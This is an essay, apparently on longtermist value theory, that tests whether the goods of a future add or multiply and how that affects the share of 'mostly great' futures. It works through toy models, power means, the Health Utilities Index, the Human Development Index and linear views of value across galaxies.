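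Someone else might keep roughly her current values and expect them to guide almost none of the future. She needs only her own part of the universe to go as she hopes, and the rest to contain nothing she finds morally repugnant. This is an easygoing view about value itself. It would also justify refusing the 10% gamble, because common-sense utopia would give her nearly everything she wanted and the other galaxies could add very little.

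Her second condition may be stricter than it sounds. If a hundred settled regions each have an independent 99.9% chance of avoiding anything repugnant, the chance that all of them do is about 90%. With ten thousand regions, it falls to about 0.005%, which makes her view extremely fussy. She can avoid this by tolerating a few bad regions, or by expecting the same laws to prevent the worst practices everywhere. Moorhouse suggests that trade might also help her meet the condition.

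The remaining view relies on trade. It holds that people can give each other what they want while giving up little that they care about themselves. Someone who mainly wants Earth to stay wild and its old cultures to survive could offer to give up any claim to distant galaxies in return. She might get almost everything she cares about from a tiny share of the resources, as long as the others kept to the agreement. Only people with modest wants can be optimistic for this reason. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would get very little from a small protected part of the universe, and would count every galaxy that others used differently as a loss.

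## Adding, multiplying and the options between

One serious flaw can ruin a future only if the future's strengths can't make up for it, and whether they can depends on how the goods of a future combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying them, because a future of happy, free clones seems far from ideal, and so does a future of happy, very diverse people engineered to be drones.

### Combining five scores

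Suppose we judge a future on happiness, freedom, variety, equality and the treatment of digital minds, and give it a score between 0 and 1 on each. If we call the scores *x*₁ to *x*₅, the additive model is a weighted sum:

V = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

The weights add up to 1. If each weight is 0.2, the sum is the plain average, and raising happiness by 0.1 always adds 0.02 to the value of the future, however badly that future treats digital minds.

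The multiplicative model uses the product instead:

V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅

A score of 0 on any dimension now makes the whole future worthless, and raising one score adds more value when the others are high.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of this product. It is also 0 if any score is 0, but like the average, it always lies between the lowest and highest scores. If every score is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5, while the product is 1/32.

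The average and the geometric mean both belong to a family called power means, which have the formula

M = [(*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + *x*₃ʳ + *x*₄ʳ + *x*₅ʳ) / 5]^(1/*r*)

Setting *r* = 1 gives the average, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0. At *r* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *r* falls further it approaches the lowest of the five scores. The lower *r* is, the less a strength on one dimension can compensate for a weakness on another. The product is the fifth power of the geometric mean and is not itself a power mean.

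We can compare these rules by applying them to two futures. A lopsided future scores 0.9 on everything except the treatment of digital minds, where it scores 0.1. An even future scores 0.6 on everything.

| Rule | Lopsided future | Even future |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*r* = 1) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (*r* → 0) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean (*r* = −1) | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score (*r* → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
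| Product | 0.066 | 0.078 |

The lopsided future scores higher under the average, but the even future scores higher under the other four rules. Both futures score very low under the product. Even with no glaring flaw, the even future gets less than a tenth of the value of a perfect one under that rule.

### When only a sum or a product will do

Decision theorists have a partial justification for considering these formulas rather than others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) traces it to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The justification relies on a condition called utility independence. A group of goods is utility independent of the rest if our preferences between gambles over that group stay the same whatever the levels of the other goods. For example, if freedom is utility independent of happiness, a person's willingness to risk some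 freedom for the chance of more doesn't depend on how happy people are.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) explains that if every group of goods meets this condition, the value of a future must be either a sum of separate functions, one for each good, or a product of such functions plus a constant. If only each good on its own is independent of the rest, the value may not take either form. We may then need a separate number for every combination of goods, and five goods have 31 combinations.

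Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give one formula that covers both cases:

1 + *k*V = (1 + *kk*₁*x*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*x*₂) … (1 + *kk*₅*x*₅)

Here *k*₁ is the value of a future that is perfect on the first dimension and scores 0 on all the others, and *k*₂ to *k*₅ are the same for the other dimensions. The constant *k* is set so that a perfect future is worth 1. If *k*₁ to *k*₅ add up to 1, *k* is 0 and the value is a weighted sum. If *k*₁ to *k*₅ are all close to 0, because no single good is worth much alone, the value is close to the pure product.

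There are many views between these extremes. Suppose a future with one of the five goods in perfect form and none of the others would still have 5% of the value of a perfect future. Then *k* is about 14.7, the lopsided future is worth 0.49, and the even future is worth 0.35. On this view the goods complement one another, but the lopsided future is still better, as it is when the scores are averaged. So a person can reject simple addition without believing that one terrible score ruins a future.

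Utility independence is a strong condition, and *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* says that preferences do not always meet conditions of this kind. Preferences about population size are a clear example. Most people who think a larger happy population is better also think a larger miserable one is worse, so their preference about size reverses when wellbeing becomes negative.

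The product also gives strange results when scores can be negative. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a future that was horrible in two ways could come out better than extinction. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 prevents this, but then no future can be worse than extinction. The product is therefore at best a model of the futures that are better than extinction.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model

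To see how rare very good futures would be if goods multiplied, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine scoring a future at random on each dimension. Every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and each is independent of the others. The future's value is the product of its scores.

The expected value of a future with *N* dimensions is then 1/2 to the power *N*, while the expected average score remains 0.5. With five dimensions, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a product of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a product of about 0.48. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

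These figures do not yet tell us how many futures are mostly great, because that depends on the value of a best feasible future. In the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill put this at the 99.9th percentile instead of their usual 99.99th. If we keep to the 99.99th, we can calculate the share from a standard formula. The chance that the product of five such scores exceeds some number *v* is

1 − *v*(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24)

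where L is the natural logarithm of 1/*v*. This chance is 0.01% when *v* is about 0.641, so that is the product for a best feasible future. A mostly-great future needs half as much, about 0.321, and the formula gives a chance of 0.62% that a future reaches it. In other words, only about one future in 160 is mostly great.

We can do the same calculation for the average and the geometric mean, using the same random scores.

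| Rule | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures at least half as good | Expected value as a fraction of the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.917 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0.915 | 35% | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.641 | 0.62% | 0.05 |

By the 1% threshold, the product is fussy on this model and the other two rules are very easygoing.

One disastrous score is enough to spoil a future, but that only partly explains why the product gives such a low share of mostly-great futures. A score below 0.321 on any dimension rules out a mostly-great future, even if the other four are perfect. About 14% of futures have no score that low, but only about one in 23 of those is mostly great. The rest fail because several moderate shortfalls compound. For example, a future that scores 0.7 on all five dimensions has no disastrous score, but its product is 0.168, about a quarter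 of the value of a best feasible future.

### Ranking futures and measuring the distance between them

The geometric mean of five goods is the fifth root of their product, so a future with a higher product also has a higher geometric mean. The two measures therefore always rank guaranteed futures in the same order, and they imply the same trade-offs, such as how much freedom is worth giving up for a given gain in happiness. Yet the share of mostly-great futures is under 1% using the product and 35% using the geometric mean.

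Someone who multiplies a future's scores and someone who takes their geometric mean can disagree about gambles. Suppose they must choose between a future that scores 0.8 on each of five goods and a 50–50 gamble between a perfect future and near-term extinction. Both give the gamble an expected value of 0.5. The guaranteed future has a product of 0.33 and a geometric mean of 0.8, so the first person prefers the gamble and the second prefers the guarantee. Discussing the importance of freedom or happiness won't settle this, because they disagree about how to combine the scores.

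Ha and Haddawy describe the difference with two terms from decision theory. A *value function* only has to rank guaranteed outcomes correctly, so we can stretch or squeeze its numbers as long as their order stays the same. A *utility function* has to rank gambles by their expected value, so the gaps between its numbers matter. The gamble-based scale in this debate is a utility function, so ranking guaranteed futures cannot show that one of them has less than half the value of the best.

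The width of the target therefore depends on both how far a strength can make up for a weakness and how steeply value rises as a future improves. Halving all five scores halves the value under a power mean, but divides it by 32 under the product.

We can separate the effects of these two questions by changing the answer to one at a time. Raising the average to the fifth power doesn't change how it ranks guaranteed futures, so strengths still compensate fully for weaknesses, but value now rises as steeply as it does with the product.

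| How futures rank | Share mostly great if halving every score halves the value | Share mostly great if halving every score divides the value by 32 |
|---|---|---|
| By their average score | 62% | 0.86% |
| By their geometric mean | 35% | 0.62% |

Moving from the left column to the right changes the figures far more than moving from the top row to the bottom. The top right-hand figure is below 1%, even though a high score on one dimension can fully make up for a low score on another. At the opposite extreme, where a future is only as good as its lowest score, 6.5% of futures are still mostly great if halving every score halves the value. That is about ten times as many as with the product.

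So most of the narrowness in the toy model comes from the steepness of the scale, and much less from goods complementing one another. Someone could have an easygoing view while agreeing that happiness without freedom is worth little, or a fussy view while being happy to trade any good for any other.

The two questions are not completely independent, however. The fifth power of the average violates utility independence, because a person who used it would take different risks with freedom depending on how happy people were. Anyone who accepts utility independence for every group of goods must therefore reject the fifth power. The geometric mean meets the condition, as the product does, because it multiplies the fifth roots of the scores and so is also a product of separate functions. Bacchus and Grove's result allows any such functions, so the claim that the value of the future is a product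 is compatible with both 0.62% and 35%.

To choose between them, we need to know what a score means. One way to define a score is to ask how good a future with that score would be if it were perfect in every other respect. In the toy model, a future that scores 0.5 on freedom and is otherwise perfect is worth 0.5, so it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between perfection and extinction. With the geometric mean, it is worth 0.87. Someone who would refuse to swap this future for any gamble with less than an 87% chance of perfection thinks the lack of freedom is much less bad than the toy model implies.

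We can then restate the disagreement as one about probabilities. In the toy model, each dimension has a 50% chance of being so bad that it would remove more than half the value of an otherwise perfect future. With the geometric mean, a dimension would have to score below 1/32 to do that, so the chance is only about 3%. For digital minds, for example, the question becomes how likely people are to treat them so badly that this alone would make an otherwise perfect future no better than a coin toss between perfection and extinction. Someone who thinks this is as likely as not should find the toy model reasonable, at least for that dimension, but someone who thinks it very unlikely should expect a much wider target, even if they agree that goods multiply.

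### Which assumptions make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the model only as an illustration and give no evidence that the scores are uniform, that they are independent or that there are five of them. The result is sensitive to all of these choices. In each row below, everything not mentioned stays as in the original model.

| Assumptions | Share mostly great, product | Share mostly great, average |
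|---|---|---|
| Original model with five factors | 0.6% | 62% |
| Two factors | 16% | 51% |
| Four factors | 1.5% | – |
| Ten factors | 0.08% | 84% |
| Perfectly correlated factors | 13% | 50% |
| No factor below 0.5 | 8% | 100% |
| No factor below 0.8 | 95% | 100% |
| Best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

**The number of factors.** The product's share first falls below 1% at five factors. Adding more factors narrows the target if we multiply them but widens it if we average them, because good and bad luck on different factors then tend to cancel out. A long list of things that could go wrong therefore supports a fussy view only if the items multiply.

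They must also be separate. If freedom and self-government are really one good under two names, counting both squares its effect on the product. With the geometric mean, going from five factors to ten raises the share from 35% to about 43%, since the root we take grows with the number of factors. So extra factors narrow the target in the toy model largely because each of them also makes the scale steeper. (The number of factors affects how much a single improvement is worth, too.)

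**Independence.** If the factors are perfectly correlated, a future has the same score on all five dimensions. The share of mostly-great futures then rises to 13% for the product. It falls to 50% for the average, because high scores on some dimensions can no longer offset low scores on others. All the power means are identical when the scores are equal, so the remaining gap between 13% and 50% comes entirely from the steepness of the scale.

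Correlation affects the expected value of a future only if its goods combine in some way other than addition. Bacchus and Grove give a small example in which being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1 and being neither 0. If someone has an even chance of each and the two are independent, the expected value is 2. If health and wealth always come together, the chance of each is still 50%, but the expected value rises to 2.5. MacAskill points out that in the toy model, perfect correlation raises the expected product from 1/32 to 1/6 without improving the expected score on any dimension.

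A choice can even have a higher expected score on every dimension and be worse overall. Ha and Haddawy compare two plans when value is the product of two scores. The first plan yields scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so the expected score is 1/2 on each dimension but the product is always 0. The second yields (1, 0) with probability 1/4, (0, 1) with probability 1/4, and (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2. Its expected score is only 5/12 on each dimension, but its expected product is 1/18. This reversal cannot happen if the scores are independent under both plans, or if value is a sum.

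The value of correlation leads MacAskill, in the fifth essay of the Forethought series, to the uncomfortable conclusion that it might be better for one person to make all the important decisions, even if that person did somewhat worse on each of them than many separate decision-makers would. In the model, the ruler could do quite a lot worse. If the ruler's scores were always equal to one another but 28% lower than in the perfectly correlated case, the expected product would still be about 1/32. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but warns against acting on it without more investigation, because centralised power has a terrible record. The toy model also leaves out futures much worse than extinction, which a bad ruler who did badly on everything could produce. Better reasoning throughout society could also create correlation without a ruler, by improving decisions about digital minds,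 population and space at the same time.

The product's share depends on how low a factor can fall. Raising the minimum score to 0.2 increases the share only to 1.3%, while a minimum of 0.5 increases it to 8% and a minimum of 0.8 to 95%. So if wealth and freedom reliably prevent the worst mistakes on every dimension, multiplication does little harm. Easygoing liberals could then accept the multiplicative model, but they would need to explain what keeps the score for digital minds above 0.8.

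Raising the minimum to 0.8 also raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9, so the improvement could come from either change. Suppose each factor instead has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of being 0. The average score is still 0.9, but only 59% of futures (0.9 to the power of 5) are mostly great, compared with 95% when the minimum is 0.8. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the higher average, and the rest comes from the absence of disasters.

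The minimum also depends on where we put the zero on each dimension. Moving the zero on the equality scale can reverse the ranking of two futures if we multiply the scores, but not if we add them, because then every future's total changes by the same amount. When we multiply, a score of 0 for equality has to mean that the future is no better than extinction, however happy and free its people are. Few people believe this about equality, so the lowest realistic score may be well above 0. A true zero is easier to defend for happiness, since a future without any happiness might well be worthless.

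The gap between 0.6% and 35% in the original model comes from the choice of scale, the product or its fifth root. The choice of benchmark matters less, but it can still move the result across the 1% threshold. If we take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do in their toy model, 1.6% of futures are mostly great, so the model is not quite fussy by their rough standard. If we measure against a perfect future, the share falls to about 0.08%.

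In the toy model, even a perfect future is worth only 1.56 times as much as one at the 99.99th percentile, because every score stops at 1. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* who was concerned about value hidden in the top 0.01% of futures therefore has little reason to worry here. If one factor were the number of happy people, and that number could keep growing with available resources, the best futures could be worth vastly more than the 99.99th-percentile benchmark.

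## Evidence on whether goods multiply

The toy model shows how rare very good futures would be if goods multiplied, but it gives no reason to think they do. Philosophers have argued about this question for over a century, mostly using examples from single lives. Decision theorists have worked out which choices would reveal the answer, and health researchers have asked people to make such choices.

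### Organic unities

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A whole whose value differs from that sum is called an organic unity. In Moore's first example, which *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) describes, he thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does consciousness by itself, but that a person's awareness of a beautiful object is worth far more than the two added together.

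In this example each part is worth more when the other is present, as happens when goods multiply. Other organic unities work differently. If one person enjoys another's suffering, simple addition implies that the pleasure partly makes up for the suffering, yet most people would say the pleasure makes things no better and perhaps worse. Moore also believed that punishing a wicked person can improve the world, although it adds suffering to wickedness. Multiplying positive scores cannot explain either case, because raising one score would always raise the product. So organic unities are evidence against simple addition, but only some are evidence for multiplication.

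Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* considers whether a good life is just a string of good years. Some philosophers think a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if the days in each add up to the same total well-being. Heathwood notes the possible reply that improvement tends to bring other benefits and our intuitions may be responding to those. Similarly, a happy but unfree society may seem much worse than a happy and free one partly because we don't expect its happiness to last.

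### Choosing different parts

Defenders of addition can often answer such examples by changing which parts they count. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so a sadist's pleasure would add nothing to the sum. Heathwood also describes Michael Zimmerman's reply that the bare fact that someone is pleased is too incomplete to have value. Zimmerman thinks only a more detailed fact has value, such as the fact that someone is pleased by a friend's recovery. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* also defends addition, but only over the "ultimate bearers of value", which are things people want for their own sake, such as freedom from pain.

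Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how far this strategy can go. Suppose a future is either happy or unhappy, and either free or unfree. It is worth 1 if it is both happy and free, and 0 otherwise, as it would be if we multiplied the two goods. We can still write its value as a sum by applying Brown's method to four very unspecific facts, each of which rules out only one of the four possible futures:

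| Fact about the future | Value |
|---|---|
| It is not happy but unfree | 1/3 |
| It is not free but unhappy | 1/3 |
| It is not both unhappy and unfree | 1/3 |
| It is not both happy and free | −2/3 |

The first three facts are true of a happy, free future, so its value is 1. Two of the first three and the last are true of any other future, so its value is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

This keeps value additive, but the future is just as fragile, since losing freedom still removes all the value. Brown concludes that additivity doesn't matter when the parts cannot exist on their own. Freedom and happiness are such parts, because no future could consist of freedom alone. Additivity does matter for physical parts, such as the two halves of a painting. Each half could hang on a wall by itself, but Brown thinks the contrast between them can give the whole painting a value that neither half has. A galaxy full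 of people, like half a painting, could exist by itself, so whether we should add up value across galaxies is a real question.

When we ask whether the goods of a future add or multiply, we should be asking whether improving one good is worth the same amount whatever the levels of the others, not whether some sum could reproduce the right total.

### Why one comparison is not enough

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised a common kind of moral argument that takes the answer to this question for granted. Brown illustrates it with an example by the philosopher James Rachels. One man sets out to drown his young cousin and does so. Another sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and therefore cannot make active euthanasia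 worse than passive euthanasia. According to Kagan, this assumes that a factor makes the same difference in every case. Killing might be no worse than letting die when the motive is murderous, but worse in other circumstances.

Thought experiments about the future can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose a happy, free future is worth 1, and losing either its freedom or its happiness alone reduces its value to 0.5. This shows that both goods matter a great deal, but it doesn't tell us whether they add or multiply. A future with neither is worth 0 if the losses add, and 0.25 if each loss halves the remaining value. We need to judge the future that lacks both goods to tell the two models apart.

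Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples of happy, free clones and happy, diverse drones each have only one flaw, so they cannot show whether goods multiply or add. The examples may persuade us that certain single flaws greatly reduce a future's value, but someone who thinks goods add can agree by giving the missing goods large weights.

### Happiness and success in a single life

Theories of wellbeing with more than one component also have to explain how goods combine. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) considers theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she is happy and succeeds in worthwhile projects. He complains that philosophers who favour such theories rarely say how the two combine, and he rejects the obvious answer of adding them.

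Sarch's first objection concerns a person who achieves an enormous amount but never enjoys any of it. If we add pleasure and success together, enough success will make this life as good as we like, yet Sarch thinks it would be cold and detached, with only a little value for the person living it. He also imagines Jerry, who accomplishes nothing but gets huge pleasure from a worthless magazine. Kerry gets a quarter as much pleasure as Jerry, plus an amount of success equal to Kerry's own pleasure. Addition makes Jerry's life twice as good as Kerry's, but Sarch thinks Kerry's success might well make up for the missing pleasure.

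Sarch develops an alternative that uses thresholds. A life is minimally good only if it contains at least a certain amount of both happiness and success. Suppose both thresholds are 10 and a minimally good life is worth 20. A life with 1,000 units of happiness and 5 of success is then worth less than 20. More happiness would still improve it, but by less and less, and never enough to reach 20. A life with 11 units of each is worth about 22.

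Sarch thinks a life without any pleasure can still have some value, whereas a pure product would make it worthless. In his view, once a life passes both thresholds, its happiness and success add up. He places the thresholds fairly low, at the level of a respectable life rather than an outstanding one. If the goods of a society combined this way, severe failures would be very damaging, but a society that did reasonably well on everything would not be fragile.

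In *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012), Sarch again rejects the simplest theory, but he favours a formula he calls the Discount/Inflation Theory over the threshold version. The case against addition still rests on intuitions about lives like Jerry's, and not everyone shares them. Heathwood has said that a similar character, a man who indulges himself all his life, may have a pathetic and undignified life that still goes well for him. On that view, Sarch has confused wellbeing with other kinds of value. The objection has less force when we judge a whole future, because dignity and achievement might make a future better even if they don't benefit anyone.

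### A gamble that separates adding from multiplying

By Keeney and Raiffa's theorem, value must be either additive or multiplicative if every group of goods is utility independent of the rest. People's answers to gambles can then show which form fits their preferences. For two goods with scores *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula that covers both forms is

V = *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + *kk*₁*k*₂*x*₁*x*₂

The last term is the interaction between the goods, and it disappears if *k* is 0.

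We can test whether *k* is 0 by offering someone two gambles in which only happiness and freedom vary. The first gives an even chance of perfect happiness with perfect freedom, or no happiness with no freedom. The second gives an even chance of perfect happiness with no freedom, or perfect freedom with no happiness. In each gamble, each good has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of being absent, so anyone who simply adds the values of the two goods must be indifferent between the gambles.

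Someone who prefers the first gamble thinks the goods complement each other. For example, if either good alone is worth 0.2, the first gamble has an expected value of 0.5, the second has an expected value of only 0.2, and *k* is 15. Someone who prefers the second gamble thinks having one good makes the other less important, so *k* is negative. Keeney and Raiffa call both preferences multiplicative, although neither implies that one bad score makes the whole outcome worthless.

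### The Health Utilities Index

Health researchers use the theorem to assign numbers to illness and disability. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. Each has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible health states. Researchers could not survey people about all of them, so they needed a formula to predict most of the answers from a few.

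They surveyed a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton, Ontario. Participants rated health states on a scale called a feeling thermometer and answered questions about gambles. David Feeny and his colleagues published the resulting formula in 2002:

V = 1.371 × (*b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*₈) − 0.371

Perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0. Each *b* is 1 if the attribute is normal and lower if it is impaired. The researchers checked the formula by surveying a separate group. For 73 health states, its scores agreed well with the directly measured ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.88).

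Someone whose only health problem is severe pain that prevents most activities has a pain multiplier of 0.55, so her score is 1.371 × 0.55 − 0.371 = 0.38. According to the formula, living in this state is as good as a gamble with a 38% chance of perfect health and a 62% chance of death. Participants in the debate about the future measure value in a similar way, but with extinction in place of death.

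We can also use the formula to see what happens when problems combine. The last column below adds up the losses that each problem would cause in an otherwise healthy person.

| Health state | Score from the formula | Score if single costs added up |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Very unhappy only | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Severe pain and very unhappy | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Second level on all eight attributes, mostly mild problems | 0.52 | 0.42 |
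| Worst level on all eight attributes | −0.36 | −3.84 |

Curing the pain is worth 0.62 to the person who is otherwise healthy but only about 0.39 to the one who is also very unhappy. Good health in one respect is therefore worth more when the rest of a person's health is good, as the multiplicative model predicts.

Yet multiplying makes combinations of problems less bad than adding the loss each would cause in an otherwise perfect life. When those separate losses are held fixed, each further problem removes only a share of the value that remains. Good health is fragile on this index because single problems lower the score so much. The worst level of any attribute except speech is enough to bring an otherwise healthy person's score below 0.5, and an additive formula could assign the same losses to single problems.

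The researchers chose the multiplicative form in advance and then estimated its parameters. Its good predictions show that it works reasonably well for health, but other formulas might work too.

### A good life with chronic pain

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar case to support the multiplicative model. They describe someone whose health, relationships and material comfort are all excellent, except that she has chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. She is one problem away from the best life feasible today, but they suggest that her wellbeing might be much closer to a typical person's than to what it would be without that problem.

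The health index supports the claim about how bad severe pain can be. It also shows how much the degree of pain matters, since moderate to severe pain that prevents only some activities gives a score of 0.68. But an additive model with a large weight on pain would explain the example equally well. It would be evidence of multiplication if curing the pain did less good for someone whose life was also going badly in other ways, and the Hamilton survey suggests that it would.

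A life can also be closer in value to a typical life than to the best one without losing most of the best life's value. If a typical life were worth 0.7 of the best and a life with chronic pain were worth 0.8, the life with chronic pain would be closer to the typical one but would have lost only a fifth of the best life's value. Real pain also usually interferes with work, sleep and friendships, so when we imagine a life with chronic pain, we may be counting several flaws instead of one.

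Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite the distribution of wealth, which is roughly what we would expect if a person's wealth were the product of many separate factors, including luck. People who do well on all of them can end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But this concerns how people become rich, not how much good their wealth does. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, factors that multiply to produce wealth would add to produce wellbeing, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Doubling any one factor would then add the same amount of wellbeing whatever the others are.

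### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has used both adding and multiplying to compare countries. Its Human Development Index combines scores for life expectancy, education and income per person. The index was the plain average of the three scores until 2010, when the Programme switched to the geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

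Using a geometric mean instead of a plain average can make a large difference, as it does for Zimbabwe. The 2010 report listed the country's life expectancy as 47 years and its annual income as $176 per person. Its scores were about 0.43 for life expectancy, 0.52 for education and 0.01 for income. The plain average of these scores is 0.32, and the geometric mean is 0.14.

Much of this gap comes from where the Programme set the zero of its income scale. It had chosen $163, the lowest income in its records, which put Zimbabwe barely above zero. Moving the zero to $100, as the Programme did the following year, raises the plain average only from 0.32 to 0.34 but nearly doubles the geometric mean, from 0.14 to 0.26.

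The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs the new formula implied. In Zimbabwe, about 50 cents more annual income per person would have made up for losing a year of life expectancy. With the plain average and the same scores, the figure would have been about $19. In a country with an annual income of $50,000 per person and a life expectancy of 80, the new formula would have required about $5,000. Ravallion argued that the index now put far too little weight on longer lives in poor countries, and that most of its users would not realise this.

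The low figure for Zimbabwe results from multiplying the scores. When one score is close to zero, a tiny improvement is a large proportional increase, which can outweigh serious losses in other scores. Likewise, in a multiplicative model of the future, raising freedom from 0.01 to 0.02 would compensate for halving happiness, even from 1 to 0.5, and few people would accept that trade.

Ravallion preferred a formula that gives each component diminishing returns and then adds the results. Very low scores still lower the total sharply, but the value of one component doesn't depend on the others. So we can deny that goods fully compensate for one another without accepting that they multiply. The 2010 change is weak evidence about how goods combine, because the Programme chose its formula on principle and did not fit it to anyone's preferences.

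### From lives and countries to whole futures

A flaw in a society may affect only some of its members. Suppose a tenth of the people in an otherwise perfectly healthy society have severe pain. Their scores fall to 0.38, but the society's average is still 0.94. So even if goods multiply within each life, a society can remain close to the best when value is added across lives. The loss would be much larger if everyone had the flaw, as might happen if a civilisation designed all its minds according to a mistaken theory of wellbeing.

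Some goods, such as equality, belong to a society as a whole and have no counterpart on the health index. The index also covers only the range from very poor health to normal human health. A best feasible future might contain lives far better than any the people of Hamilton had in mind. Their answers do not show whether goods still complement each other at that level, and if Sarch's threshold theory is right, goods stop doing so.

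The people surveyed were also thinking about their own health, which they know something about. Researchers could offer people Keeney and Raiffa's gambles with whole civilisations at stake, and ask whether they would risk having neither freedom nor happiness for a chance of both, or would rather be sure of just one. The answers would bear more directly on whether goods multiply in a future, but they would be much less reliable than answers about health, because nobody has experience of choosing between civilisations.

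## Views on which value grows with resources without limit

Even if we agree on how good a particular society is, whether we add its goods or multiply them, we still have to decide how much value a second, identical society would add. On a linear view, each additional copy adds as much value as the first, so the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to the physical resources, space and time it controls. The total view is the standard example, since twice the resources can support twice as many equally happy people.

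### Why linear views are separable

Linear views are separable, meaning that if we divide the universe into large enough parcels, each adds its own value whatever the others contain. A galaxy of flourishing people is worth the same whether the next galaxy is empty or full. If each of *n* identical parcels is worth *v*, together they are worth *nv*, so a graph of value against resources is a straight line. On any other kind of view, what a parcel adds depends on how many others there are.

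Separability only concerns how the parcels combine, so someone can multiply happiness by freedom within each galaxy and still add up the values of the galaxies. It also concerns only what things are worth for their own sake, not how useful they are. Usefulness can depend on what else exists: a tenth hospital does less good than the first in the same city, and neighbouring regions can make each other richer through trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that such practical effects even out at very large scales, so that a civilisation with twice as many galaxies could create about twice as much value.

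They set aside superlinear views, on which each extra galaxy adds more value than the last, because these are even fussier and imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for a chance of settling space slightly faster. They also set aside views on which each galaxy adds less than the last but total value has no upper limit, because these violate separability and still imply that it is worth risking a wonderful future for a tiny chance of a vast one.

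### The size of the reachable universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in two steps that linear views are fussy. The first step concerns size. They estimate, without giving a source, that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of a best feasible future. Common-sense utopia stays around one of roughly 10²² reachable stars, so even if it used its resources perfectly, it would achieve only about 10⁻²² of that value. To be mostly great, a civilisation would have to settle at least ten billion galaxies.

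The exact number of reachable galaxies hardly matters, because even if there were only a thousand, a perfect Milky Way would achieve just 0.1% of the possible value. It matters more whether anyone else would put the other galaxies to good use, because then less value would be lost if we never settled them. It also matters whether humanity has a realistic chance of settling them. If a future at the 99.99th percentile reached only a hundred galaxies, the benchmark would fall and a perfect Milky Way would be worth 1% of it.

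However, size alone might not make the target narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think that humanity will probably settle beyond the solar system if it survives. People might spread through space for profit, out of curiosity or to keep ahead of their rivals, without trying to maximise value. If half of all surviving civilisations used nearly everything within reach, half would be large enough to be mostly great. The argument therefore depends heavily on what they would do with the galaxies.

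### The best use of resources

If each parcel of resources contributes value independently, some arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know what the arrangement is, but it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are worth many times more than the rest. If so, a universe full of free and happy people could still lack most of the possible value.

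Suppose a civilisation controls every reachable galaxy and puts 1% of its resources to the best use, which produces 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources as its other uses. If we divide the resources into 100 equal parcels and an ordinary parcel is worth 1, the total value is 1,000 + 99 = 1,099. Putting all 100 parcels to the best use would produce 100,000, so the civilisation achieves about 1.1% of the possible value, and 91% of that comes from the one parcel put to the best use.

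The result depends on how much better the best use is.

| How many times better the best use is | Value achieved with 1% of resources in the best use | Share of resources the best use needs for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 44% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 49.95% |

If the best use of resources is only twice as good as the ordinary one, a civilisation that never discovers it still achieves half of the possible value. But if the best use is ten times as good, the civilisation must put 44% of its resources into it to achieve half, which is nearly as demanding as when it is a thousand times as good. So the argument works if the best use is ten times as good as what people would otherwise do, even without an extraordinarily fat tail.

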